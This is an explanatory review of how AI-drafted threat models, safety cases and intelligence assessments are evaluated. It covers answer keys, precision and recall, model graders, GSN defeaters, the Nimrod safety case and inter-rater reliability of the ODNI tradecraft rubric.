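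Even a key that only sorts known threats into categories can be debatable. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight fairly small models, in 52 configurations, on sorting six 5G network threats into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and none was reliable enough for the task. The answer key came from one earlier paper, in which the only threat labelled as repudiation was a man-in-the-middle attack. In this attack, someone secretly relays messages between two parties, and many analysts would think first of tampering or information disclosure. A model that named those two categories and left out repudiation would have lost marks for a defensible answer.

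### Weaknesses planted on purpose

Security trainers publish deliberately vulnerable applications for people to practise on. Each flaw in them is real, so a grader can use the list of flaws as an answer key without worrying that an expert imagined one.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) checked threat models against the known flaws in two test applications. AzureGoat is a cloud application with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank is a mock bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed STRIDE rules. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made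 it exploitable.

| Tool | AzureGoat | VulnBank |
|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, some project documents | Not run | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, more project documents | Not run | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | Not run | 58 of 63 |
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI customer support. Its rules probably predate such systems, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the other 53 flaws, the tool covered 35 (66%) and ThreMoLIA's combined result covered 48 (91%).

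The score does not penalise wrong entries. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. They are right that unmatched entries are not necessarily errors, but without a penalty a tool could get full marks by listing every known attack. Combining two lists, as they did for the best VulnBank result, cannot lower the score. ThreMoLIA uses a model to remove threats it classifies as invented, but the paper does not report how well this works. The researchers also renamed the applications to make GPT-5 less likely to recognise them, but both are public, and a model might still recognise a distinctive design.

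The missing penalty matters even more in *ThreatCompute* (Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025). Its tool analyses applications that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. The paper tests it on Kubernetes Goat, another training application, whose tutorials use 30 attack techniques from a Microsoft catalogue. The tool found 29 of them, which is 97%, although the paper gives 93%.

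The tool also listed 449 techniques, counting repeats for different pairs of components, and the researchers did not report precision. Its model chose the techniques from the same Microsoft catalogue, which appears from one of the paper's charts to contain 48. Someone who copied out the entire catalogue without looking at the application would have found all 30. We can't interpret the tool's 29 out of 30 without knowing how many of the other 18 techniques it listed.

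Planted flaws also only partly match what threat models are meant to find. Analysts often write a threat model from the design, before the code exists, whereas many of the flaws in training applications are coding mistakes. These flaws also tend to be well known, because the applications' builders want learners to find them. Covering them all is some evidence that a tool knows the standard mistakes, but finding a dangerous flaw peculiar to one company's product is a harder test.

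### One draft, two sets of scores

Suppose a model lists eight threats to the insulin pump. Seven are real, and the eighth is invented, because it involves a web server the pump doesn't have. Two engineers have separately listed ten threats from the design. Another team has planted five weaknesses in a test version of the pump's software.

| Threat in the draft | Real? | On the engineers' list? | Planted in the test version? |
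|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attacker's phone poses as the wearer's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Someone alters a dose command in transit | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. A stranger reads the doses over Bluetooth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Repeated connection requests drain the battery | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. The wearer denies ordering a dose | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. A thief orders doses from an unlocked phone | Yes | Yes | No |
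| 7. Another app on the phone copies the dose log | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8. An attacker breaks into the pump's web server | No | No | No |

The draft has five matches with the engineers' list, so its precision is 5/8 (0.63) and its recall is 5/10 (0.50). The same draft has four matches with the planted weaknesses, so its precision falls to 4/8 (0.50) and its recall rises to 4/5 (0.80).

Both precision figures are too low, since seven of the eight threats are real and the true value is 0.88. The battery attack and the threat from another app count as errors against the engineers' list, just like the imaginary web server, as did the hazard that the experts missed in the earlier pump example. A developer could delete those two real threats to raise precision on the engineers' list from 0.63 to 0.83 with recall unchanged, but the wearer would be worse off.

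One remedy is for experts to examine every unmatched entry and add the real ones to the key. The engineers' list would then have 12 threats, and the draft would score 7/8 for precision and 7/12, or 0.58, for recall. This is easy with three unmatched entries but much harder with a draft like the one for Kubernetes Goat. The experts would also have read the draft's argument for each entry before judging it, so they might add some plausible but false threats to the key.

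### When a model judges the resemblance

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, Batista (2025) automated the comparison with a tool called TMEval. Batista wrote a reference threat model by hand for SUNDIAL, an application from a Portuguese engineering institute, and then had three language models draft threats for it using four prompts. Another language model scored the drafts from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: consistency with the reference, plausibility, and coverage of targets, weaknesses and attack methods. No combination of language model and prompt came close to the reference in all six STRIDE categories.

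In TMEval, the grader judges the plausibility of a draft's technical terms by comparing them with the reference, rather than by checking whether the threat could really happen, so all five scores depend on one person's threat model of one application. A correct threat that Batista had overlooked could lose marks on every dimension. We can't tell from low scores alone whether the drafts are poor or just different from the reference.

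Wimbauer and colleagues also used models as graders, to judge whether their tool had described each technique properly. Two models compared its descriptions with reference texts that ChatGPT had drafted and a security analyst had checked. The average was 6.62 out of 10. To put this in context, the researchers tried the graders on four of the reference texts:

| Text that the models graded | Average score |
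|---|---|
| The reference text itself | 9.5 |
| The reference text, slightly reworded | 7.13 |
| A description of a different technique | 3.0 |

This was a sensible check, and more studies should include one. It also shows that the 6.62 average is hard to interpret. Rewording alone lowered the score by more than two points, so the graders were partly scoring style. The average could mean that nearly all the descriptions were slightly off, or that one in eight concerned the wrong technique and the rest were correct but worded differently. That difference would matter a great deal to a security team. One of the two graders was also Mistral-NeMo, the model that wrote the descriptions, and having a model grade its own output is a known hazard.

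### What practitioners want from a threat model

All of these methods assume that a threat model is good if it contains the right threats. Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on the subject and once led Microsoft's work on it, thinks a draft can be bad for other reasons. *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a May 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, criticises an answer by Claude that appeared on the website Tom's Hardware. Claude had been asked for a code audit that included a threat model and fixes. Claude named several weaknesses, such as passwords stored as plain text and a form that let outsiders send commands to the database. It then listed "Assets at risk" and "Likely attackers".

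Shostack calls the result "a bad threat model, based on dated information" that is just credible enough to convince a non-expert. In Shostack's view, modern threat modelling starts from four questions rather than from assets or attackers: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Shostack also objects that Claude's list of assets mixes things an attacker might want, such as the user database, with ways of attacking and the consequences of an attack, which makes the list hard for developers to act on.

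In the post, Shostack does not dispute any of the weaknesses that Claude found, so a grader with a list of the flaws in that code might have given high marks to an answer that Shostack considers bad. Shostack sells threat modelling training and advertises two courses in the post, and so has a commercial interest in the claim that developers need to understand threat modelling themselves. Still, readers can see for themselves that Claude's list is muddled.

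The claim that the approach is dated is more disputed. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an archived guide from the non-profit behind the Top 10 list, says that modern threat modelling takes a potential attacker's point of view. The Carnegie Mellon post includes listing attackers and assets in its definition, and Batista's reference model for SUNDIAL has a section on assets. If any of these people wrote the rubric, "identifies the assets and the likely attackers" could well be a criterion, and Claude's answer would gain marks for the structure that Shostack rejects.

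Scandariato and colleagues say that Dhillon, a practitioner, objected to STRIDE because working through a diagram element by element takes too long. Dhillon preferred a library of 35 patterns, each of which points to likely weaknesses. For example, if a component has a web interface, the analyst checks it for two common web attacks. Citing 30 industrial projects, Dhillon reported that this method was as effective as STRIDE at finding threats and took less time, but published no data to support the claim. An analyst who used it might produce a good threat model that lacked half the sections a STRIDE rubric requires.

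People may agree more about individual threats than about the whole document. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) proposes that a useful description should be actionable (it identifies the design flaw and proposes a fix), motivated (it explains why the threat matters) and instantiated (it fits the system at hand). A traditional tool might write "User can be spoofed". An AI tool wrote that an attacker could hold up a good photograph of the user to fool the facial recognition. Both might count as the same match against an answer key, although a developer would learn far more from the second.

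Their examples also include AI output that fails these criteria. STRIDE-GPT listed logging every login attempt as a threat, when it is a countermeasure. ChatGPT warned about repeated guessing and recommended limiting attempts, which is standard advice for almost any login system.

These criteria seem better suited to grading a draft than counting its sections, but they can't replace fact-checking. A threat to the imaginary web server in the pump example could meet all three, because a model could explain exactly how someone would break into the server, what harm the wearer would suffer, and which setting to change.

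## How are safety-case arguments graded?

A hazard analysis or a threat model is largely a list, so graders can check it entry by entry. A safety case is an argument, so its reviewers also have to judge whether the reasons support the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how a growing number of researchers want safety cases for the most advanced AI systems too, but the published grades are for more conventional products, such as cars and medical pumps. These grades mostly reflect how well a case is laid out and whether it cites evidence. Many of the studies use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about security or reliability.

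### A safety case in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, explain its main elements. A claim is called a goal and appears as a rectangle. A strategy, which is the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones, is a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence, called a solution, is a circle. Here is a small part of a case for the insulin pump, with the diagram written out as a table:

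| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Losing the app cannot interrupt background insulin | (top claim) |
| St1 | Strategy | Consider each way of losing the app | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | Insulin continues if the Bluetooth connection drops | St1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report on 500 test disconnections | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | Insulin continues if the app crashes | St1 |
| D1 | Defeater | The testers never had the phone repeatedly drop out and reconnect | The link between Sn1 and G2 |

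D1 is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt the evidence without showing that the pump fails. A rebutting defeater would be evidence against the claim itself, such as a pump that stopped delivering insulin after its app crashed.

A reviewer could check whether the notation is well formed, whether the evidence supports the claims, or whether the pump is safe. Checking the notation would reveal only that G3 has nothing beneath it, and the manufacturer could fix that by attaching any test report, even one about a different pump. To check the evidence, the reviewer has to read the reports and think of D1. The reviewer still would not know whether repeated reconnection drains the battery, because only a test or an accident could show that. A safe pump could also have a badly argued safety case.

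The notation is the easiest of these to check, and reviewers can be short of time. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in all that material may end up looking mainly at the presentation.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006. All 14 people on board died. An exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry.

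The executive summary of Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes the work on the Nimrod safety case as a "tickbox" exercise. A training company has republished the summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people who drew up the case left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave concluded that the case "missed the key dangers", and that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

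The fire hazard had an entry, H73, but nobody had finished assessing it. A grader who only checked the case against a list of known hazards might have given it credit for including the fire.

The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's December 2009 statement on the review. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the consultancy Risktec, the review also proposed six principles: a safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

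These principles would make it harder to hide an unfinished assessment in paperwork. But none of them directly requires the hazards to be identified correctly, and a short, readable case can still omit a hazard such as fire. A language model can also make almost any document shorter and easier to read, so several of the principles would do little to distinguish good AI drafts from bad ones. "Home-grown" is more demanding, if it means that the people responsible for the equipment must work out the argument themselves.

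### Fallacies in real safety cases

Careful reviewers can disagree about whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claims. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then met to agree on which of their objections were sound.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
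|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In each of the two aviation cases, the reviewers agreed on only four fallacies. Some of the disagreement came from how they counted. The first case used the same bad inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped flagging it after the first few, while reviewer B flagged every one. Counting that inference once would reduce the total from 29 to 15. But the reviewers also disagreed about substance. Each found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language in the first case, with no overlap between them.

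The most common fault in the first case was irrelevant evidence. For example, the case included the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was relevant to this claim. The other three said only that parts of the training had been specified.

In the third case, both reviewers objected that the argument covered each region of airspace separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. It would be the same mistake to argue that the insulin pump is safe because the pump and the phone each work as designed.

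The two aviation cases were preliminary, so some of these gaps might have been filled later. The researchers also judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Both reviewers found the waste store's case the most convincing of the three, but it claims that the clay will stay stable enough for at least ten million years, which they could hardly check.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for. It includes verbose arguments, in which irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weak claim. Reviewers of AI drafts could benefit from a warning about this fallacy.

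### Scores for confidence

Some researchers have proposed calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. In a simple version, an engineer assigns a probability to each of the lowest-level claims and multiplies the probabilities. If the engineer is 90% sure of G2 and 90% sure of G3, and the two are independent, confidence in G1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Suppose a colleague splits each of those claims into two narrower ones and is 90% sure of each of the four. Confidence in G1 falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, although nothing about the pump has changed. The colleague should have been surer of the narrower claims, but the method relies on people to make that adjustment correctly. It also relies on them to think of D1 before they choose a number for G2.

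Published methods are more sophisticated, and many use Bayesian networks or other formal theories of evidence. Mallory Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such proposals in 2017, showed that the methods can give implausible results, and found little evidence that they would work for practising engineers. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer, without running a controlled experiment or testing the method on historical cases.

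A rough confidence score might still help engineers decide which part of an argument to work on next, since that requires much less accuracy than deciding whether to sell the pump. But a score can easily look more exact than it is, and Greenwell and colleagues include "pseudo-precision" in their list of 33 fallacies.

### Models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of the reviewing. They used four criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them in order of increasing difficulty:

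1. Argument comprehension: can the reviewer identify the claims and trace each one to its evidence?
2. Well-formedness: are there structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims with no support?
3. Expressive sufficiency: is the argument complete, unambiguous and understandable?
4. Argument criticism and defeat: are the premises enough to support the conclusion, and what defeaters are there?

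GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four cases written by people, one each for a car's lane management system, part of a self-driving system, a pump for painkillers, and an instant messaging server. The models scored each case on each criterion from 1 (no changes needed) to 5 (totally flawed). Three styles of prompt, each run five times, produced 960 reviews in total.

The models agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, even though the models' average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa can understate agreement on a five-point scale because it treats 2 versus 3 the same as 1 versus 5. Even so, a manufacturer that got a good score from one of these models would have little reason to expect a good score from another.

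Nobody compared the models' scores with scores from people, so the study can't show whether the models grade safety cases as experts would. Instead, one of the paper's co-authors read all 960 reviews and rated how informative, coherent and useful they were, again with 1 as the best score. These are the averages for the hardest criterion, criticism and defeat, when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example:

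| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |

A review counted as informative if it explained concretely what was wrong, where and why. Coherence mainly measured how often the model made things up. In one person's opinion, the reviews were therefore almost perfectly informative but only moderately useful. One of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters may help explain the gap. It was that test logs might not support claims about both design and operation if they did not comprehensively cover both. This is true, but the same objection could be raised about almost any test logs.

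The models were most useful for checking well-formedness, where some of the faults were easy to verify. For example, the painkiller pump's case gave several different goals the same label. All the models could find at least half of these duplicates, but none consistently found them all. Gemini reported that two goals labelled G3 both lacked evidence, when one of them had it. A simple script would find every duplicate label, so there is little reason to use a language model for this. These four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but there would still be no human scores to compare them with.

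### Defeaters written by GPT-4

A model can also write defeaters, and somebody then has to decide which are worth engineers' time. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, trained a classifier to do this. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. The defeaters challenged two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

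Two reviewers scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. A part scored 0 if absent or non-compliant, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. In one defeater, GPT-4 objected that the collider relied entirely on one system to detect dangerous beam loss, and that a fault in that system would put the collider at risk. The reviewers gave the "what" and the "where" 2 each, and the "why" 1.

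These marks measure how well GPT-4 described a flaw, not whether the flaw exists. A reviewer might well call a claim unreasonable if they knew it was false, but a specific and plausible objection could get full marks even if the engineers had already dealt with it.

The reviewers did not agree much about the descriptions either. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the three parts and two safety cases. For the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same mark 42 times out of 75, and about 43 matches would be expected by chance.

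Rohlinger and colleagues trained the classifier mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had marked the same way, and tested it mainly on ones they had marked differently. Its average F1 score for the "what" and "why" parts was 0.84, but the researchers seem to have counted a mark as correct if it matched either reviewer. Neither reviewer gave a 0 to any of these parts in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2. In those cases, only a 0 from the classifier would have counted as wrong.

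Based on the published tallies, a program that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer about 93% of the time. The classifier came close to doing this, answering 2 for 169 of the 184 parts. Its F1 score against each reviewer separately was between 0.43 and 0.69.

The paper also reports that the classifier agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other on these parts. This is weak evidence of objectivity, because the researchers chose test items on which the reviewers disagreed.

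Another approach is to test whether a model can find the same defeaters as people. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA describe a study that asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in such studies were published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating them. The examples are also small compared with a real safety case.

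Graydon and Lehman also point out that some published "defeaters" are just ways for the system to fail, such as a power cut, which a hazard analysis should already have found. A model that lists these may be repeating earlier work instead of criticising the argument. They suggest comparing models with people who have a checklist of common defeaters, since a checklist would be a cheap alternative to a model. This would be a fairer test than comparing models with people who have no help.

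### Whole cases drafted by AI

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which described a test of how well the models did. They concluded in May 2025 that none had shown the models could do the job. The newer studies have bigger samples, but they still don't settle whether the models can.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares safety cases written by GPT-4o with human versions from two earlier studies. Ikhwantri and Marijan paired elements with similar wording and found a match for 99% of the human elements in one set and 75% in the other. The links between elements matched far less well, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50 respectively. They conclude that GPT-4o captures the content of a safety case more reliably than its structure.

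The 99% score may mostly reflect the length of the drafts, because the formula in the paper sets no minimum similarity for a pair. If a draft has enough elements, every human element can get a partner, even one about something else. In that set, the AI drafts averaged 16 elements and the human cases 11.5, and the average textual similarity was 0.04 out of 1. The scores for links are also hard to interpret. If the pairs are wrong, the links between them will not match. The original drafts also had no recorded links, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards.

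*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, August 2026) used a more practical criterion, whether the evidence in a case refers to a source. It describes a system that searches a company's documents and drafts cases arguing that a product meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The system wrote 70 cases for a wildfire monitor, and 307 of the 356 pieces of evidence in them (86%) referred to a source.

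The researchers say this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. It doesn't measure relevance either. The three irrelevant statements about flight crew training would all have counted in the argument's favour if each had come with a reference.

To check relevance, the researchers trained a small language model to judge whether one passage supports another. On 24 pairs of passages from an independent auditor's records, it was right 88% of the time. But many of its training examples of "no support" paired evidence with an unrelated claim, so it may have learned to recognise evidence that is off topic, which is easier than recognising evidence that is on topic but too weak. Such a check could easily pass the 500 clean disconnections in the pump's safety case, because they are about disconnection.

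The person in charge of the wildfire monitor, who also co-wrote the paper, reviewed a small sample of this model's verdicts and considered only 42% technically correct. The sample is too small to show that the 88% is wrong, but the gap is large enough that a company should not rely on the automatic check.

The 49 pieces of evidence without a reference may be the most useful part of the result. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that these point to gaps in documentation that the company could fill before an audit. An engineer would still have to read the source for each of the other 307.

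## Do raters agree when they use the intelligence community's rubric?

Most of the researchers who graded AI-drafted safety and security documents made up their own criteria. US intelligence agencies have an official rubric for written judgements under uncertainty, and researchers have tested it in three experiments. One rater's score was a poor guide to another's, and the average of three raters' scores was only just reliable enough to be acceptable.

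Whether raters agree already matters for AI drafts. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks how to verify that a language model's output meets the tradecraft standards. The CIA wants AI to compare drafts with those standards. If trained people can't agree on whether a report meets them, it is unclear whose verdict a model should match.

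### From Iraq to a rating scale

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One important source, code-named Curve Ball, had described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The only US intelligence official who had met Curve Ball raised doubts with the CIA. The deputy chief of its Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", though the agency might owe somebody a brief warning. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) recounts this exchange in its history of the reforms that followed.

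Several inquiries blamed the intelligence agencies for the Iraq estimate and for failing to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required regular reviews of finished intelligence reports. Reviewers had to check whether a report described the quality of its sources, expressed uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgements, and considered alternatives.

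Legislators chose these four criteria, which became the first tradecraft standards. Intelligence officials at ODNI added four more when they issued the standards in Directive 203 in 2007, and they added a ninth in 2015, according to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024).

Scholars disagree about whether the standards address what went wrong. Much of the scholarship that Marcoci and colleagues review blames policymakers more than analysts. With a rule about describing sources, more readers might have seen the doubts about Curve Ball, but the rule could not have made them act on those doubts. Other critics call the standards common sense that analysts already followed. If the standards were only common sense, raters should easily agree on whether a report meets them.

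### Nine standards and four levels

The current directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), describes each standard in a paragraph or more. Bishop gives the one-word names analysts use for them.

| Standard | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements |
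| Distinguishing | Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgements |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address what matters to the reader, including the implications |
| Logic | Argue clearly and logically |
| Consistency | Explain whether its judgements have changed since earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgements and assessments |
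| Visual | Use effective visual information where appropriate |

Some of the directive's requirements are very specific. It lists seven probability bands and the words for each. "Unlikely", for example, means 20% to 45%. The health ministry that read "We judge it unlikely that a criminal group will attack pumps of this type" might have imagined a probability closer to 5%, for which the directive's terms are "remote" or "very unlikely". The directive also forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so the pump assessment correctly put its "moderate" confidence in a separate one.

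To grade reports, ODNI turned the standards into the ODNI Rating Scale, a 26-page document that it does not appear to have published. For most of the standards, the rater chooses poor, fair, good or excellent, using a definition, a description of each level and about a page of notes.

The accuracy standard has different levels: unclear, conditioned and unconditioned. These describe how a judgement is worded. For the pump, they might correspond to the following sentences:

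- Unclear: "Attacks on pumps remain a possibility."
- Conditioned: "If the manufacturer does not fix the app, criminals will probably attack pumps within a year."
- Unconditioned: "Criminals will probably attack pumps within a year."

In the experiments, the third kind of sentence received the most points, whether or not it was true. This is because the rater usually can't know what will happen, and the directive says that clarity "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available", whereas a vague judgement can never be checked. But calling this score "accuracy" is misleading, since a manager who sees top marks for it will naturally assume that somebody has checked the facts. The false report about the Chinese ship could have received those marks by stating flatly what was on board.

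### How the agencies use it

ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports and sends its findings to Congress. Two evaluators assess each report independently and then discuss it, and a third checks the result. The directive also requires every agency to run its own evaluation programme.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) found uneven practice at four military organisations. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres were holding evaluation boards. Cyber Command, which was not required to hold them, had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. All four had not trained some new analysts in the standards during the pandemic, and the inspectors warned that analysts might apply the standards inconsistently.

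A law passed in December 2022 requires annual training in the standards and makes agencies tell Congress how they take compliance into account in performance reviews, bonuses and promotions. Agreement between raters therefore matters more to analysts, because a grade may affect their pay or promotion.

### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

As part of a larger team, the three researchers ran the most informative test at the University of Melbourne and published the results in 2019. The team hired 15 people with experience marking essays who had humanities research degrees or were studying for them. None had used the Rating Scale before. The raters spent two hours practising on sample reports and debating how to apply the criteria, until they seemed to share an interpretation. Then, over four working days, each graded the same 64 reports independently, in a random order and under supervision.

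The reports were answers to four made-up intelligence problems, each supplied with all the information needed to solve it. Their writers included junior analysts from an intelligence organisation, members of the team building the writing platform, and people who responded to Facebook advertisements. Because there were no earlier reports to be consistent with, the researchers dropped the consistency standard and added up the scores on the other eight.

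They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports:

ICC = variance between reports / (variance between reports + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Suppose two raters grade three assessments of the threat to insulin pumps.

| Assessment | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|
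| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 14 |

Y scores every assessment four points lower than X, so the raters rank the assessments identically and an ordinary correlation between their scores would be 1. But the gap matters if 12 is the pass mark, because B passes with X and fails with Y. The assessments' average scores are 8, 12 and 16, which have a variance of 16. The raters' averages are 14 and 10, with a variance of 8. There is no residual variance, so the ICC is 16 / (16 + 8), or 0.67.

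That is the version for absolute agreement, which the Melbourne team used. Other versions ignore differences that arise because one rater is consistently harsher than another. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that choosing between versions is complicated.

The ICC for a single Melbourne rater was 0.366 (95% confidence interval 0.268 to 0.495). A little over a third of the variation in one rater's scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from differences between raters and unexplained inconsistencies. By the convention the researchers followed, an ICC below 0.40 is "poor".

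The raters' comments suggest some causes. One rater had trouble telling "fair" from "good" because the scale distinguishes them by a little detail versus considerable detail, and three or four sentences seemed to fall between the two. Some standards also cover several things at once, so a rater has to give a single mark to a report that describes its sources meticulously but omits its methods.

### How many raters are enough?

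Averaging several raters' scores helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out, while the differences between reports remain. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater, then for k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters like those in Melbourne, the formula gives 3 × 0.366 / (1 + 2 × 0.366), or 0.634. The researchers also calculated the ICC directly for every possible panel of each size, so we can compare the formula's results with the average ICC at each size.

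| Raters averaged | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

The match for 15 raters doesn't test the formula, because both figures come from the same data in nearly the same way. The smaller panels do slightly worse than predicted, probably because badly matched panels lower the average more than well matched ones raise it.

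The researchers recommend at least three raters because the average for panels of three, 0.608, just reaches the "good" range, which starts at 0.60. The figure for a single panel mostly fell between 0.416 and 0.800, depending on its members, and an agency doesn't know in advance where its own panel will fall.

A stricter threshold would require more raters. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related statistic, for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. If we borrow that threshold, the formula gives seven raters. The Melbourne raters scored about 16 short reports a day, so seven scores for one report would take nearly half a day of working time in total.

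The Melbourne experiment's figure of 0.608 is for the average of three independent scores. ODNI's procedure also involves three people, but two evaluators talk until they agree and the third checks their work, so the experiment doesn't show that ODNI's procedure reaches 0.608. Discussion might correct misreadings, or the more junior evaluator might give in.

Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the raters share, such as confusing length with thoroughness.

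Unreliable grades may still be good enough to track trends. Bishop writes that ODNI and agency evaluators have seen steady improvement in rigour, as measured by the rubric. Random errors in individual grades largely cancel out over thousands of reports, so the improvement could be real even if no single grade is very reliable. The trend would be misleading if raters had become more lenient over the years. Analysts may also have learned to write for the rubric, especially since ODNI printed the standards on tens of thousands of laminated cards for them to wear on lanyards.

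### Dropping a criterion

The easiest way to improve agreement in the Melbourne study was to delete the visual standard. Without it, the average ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as it would from doubling the panel to six. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the higher figure gives an ICC of about 0.51 for a single rater, up from 0.366. At that reliability, reaching 0.80 would take four raters instead of seven.

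Dropping the visual standard was reasonable for these reports, because the raters disagreed widely about it and a chart had little to do with how well someone had reasoned through the problems. A satellite imagery agency might well want to keep the standard.

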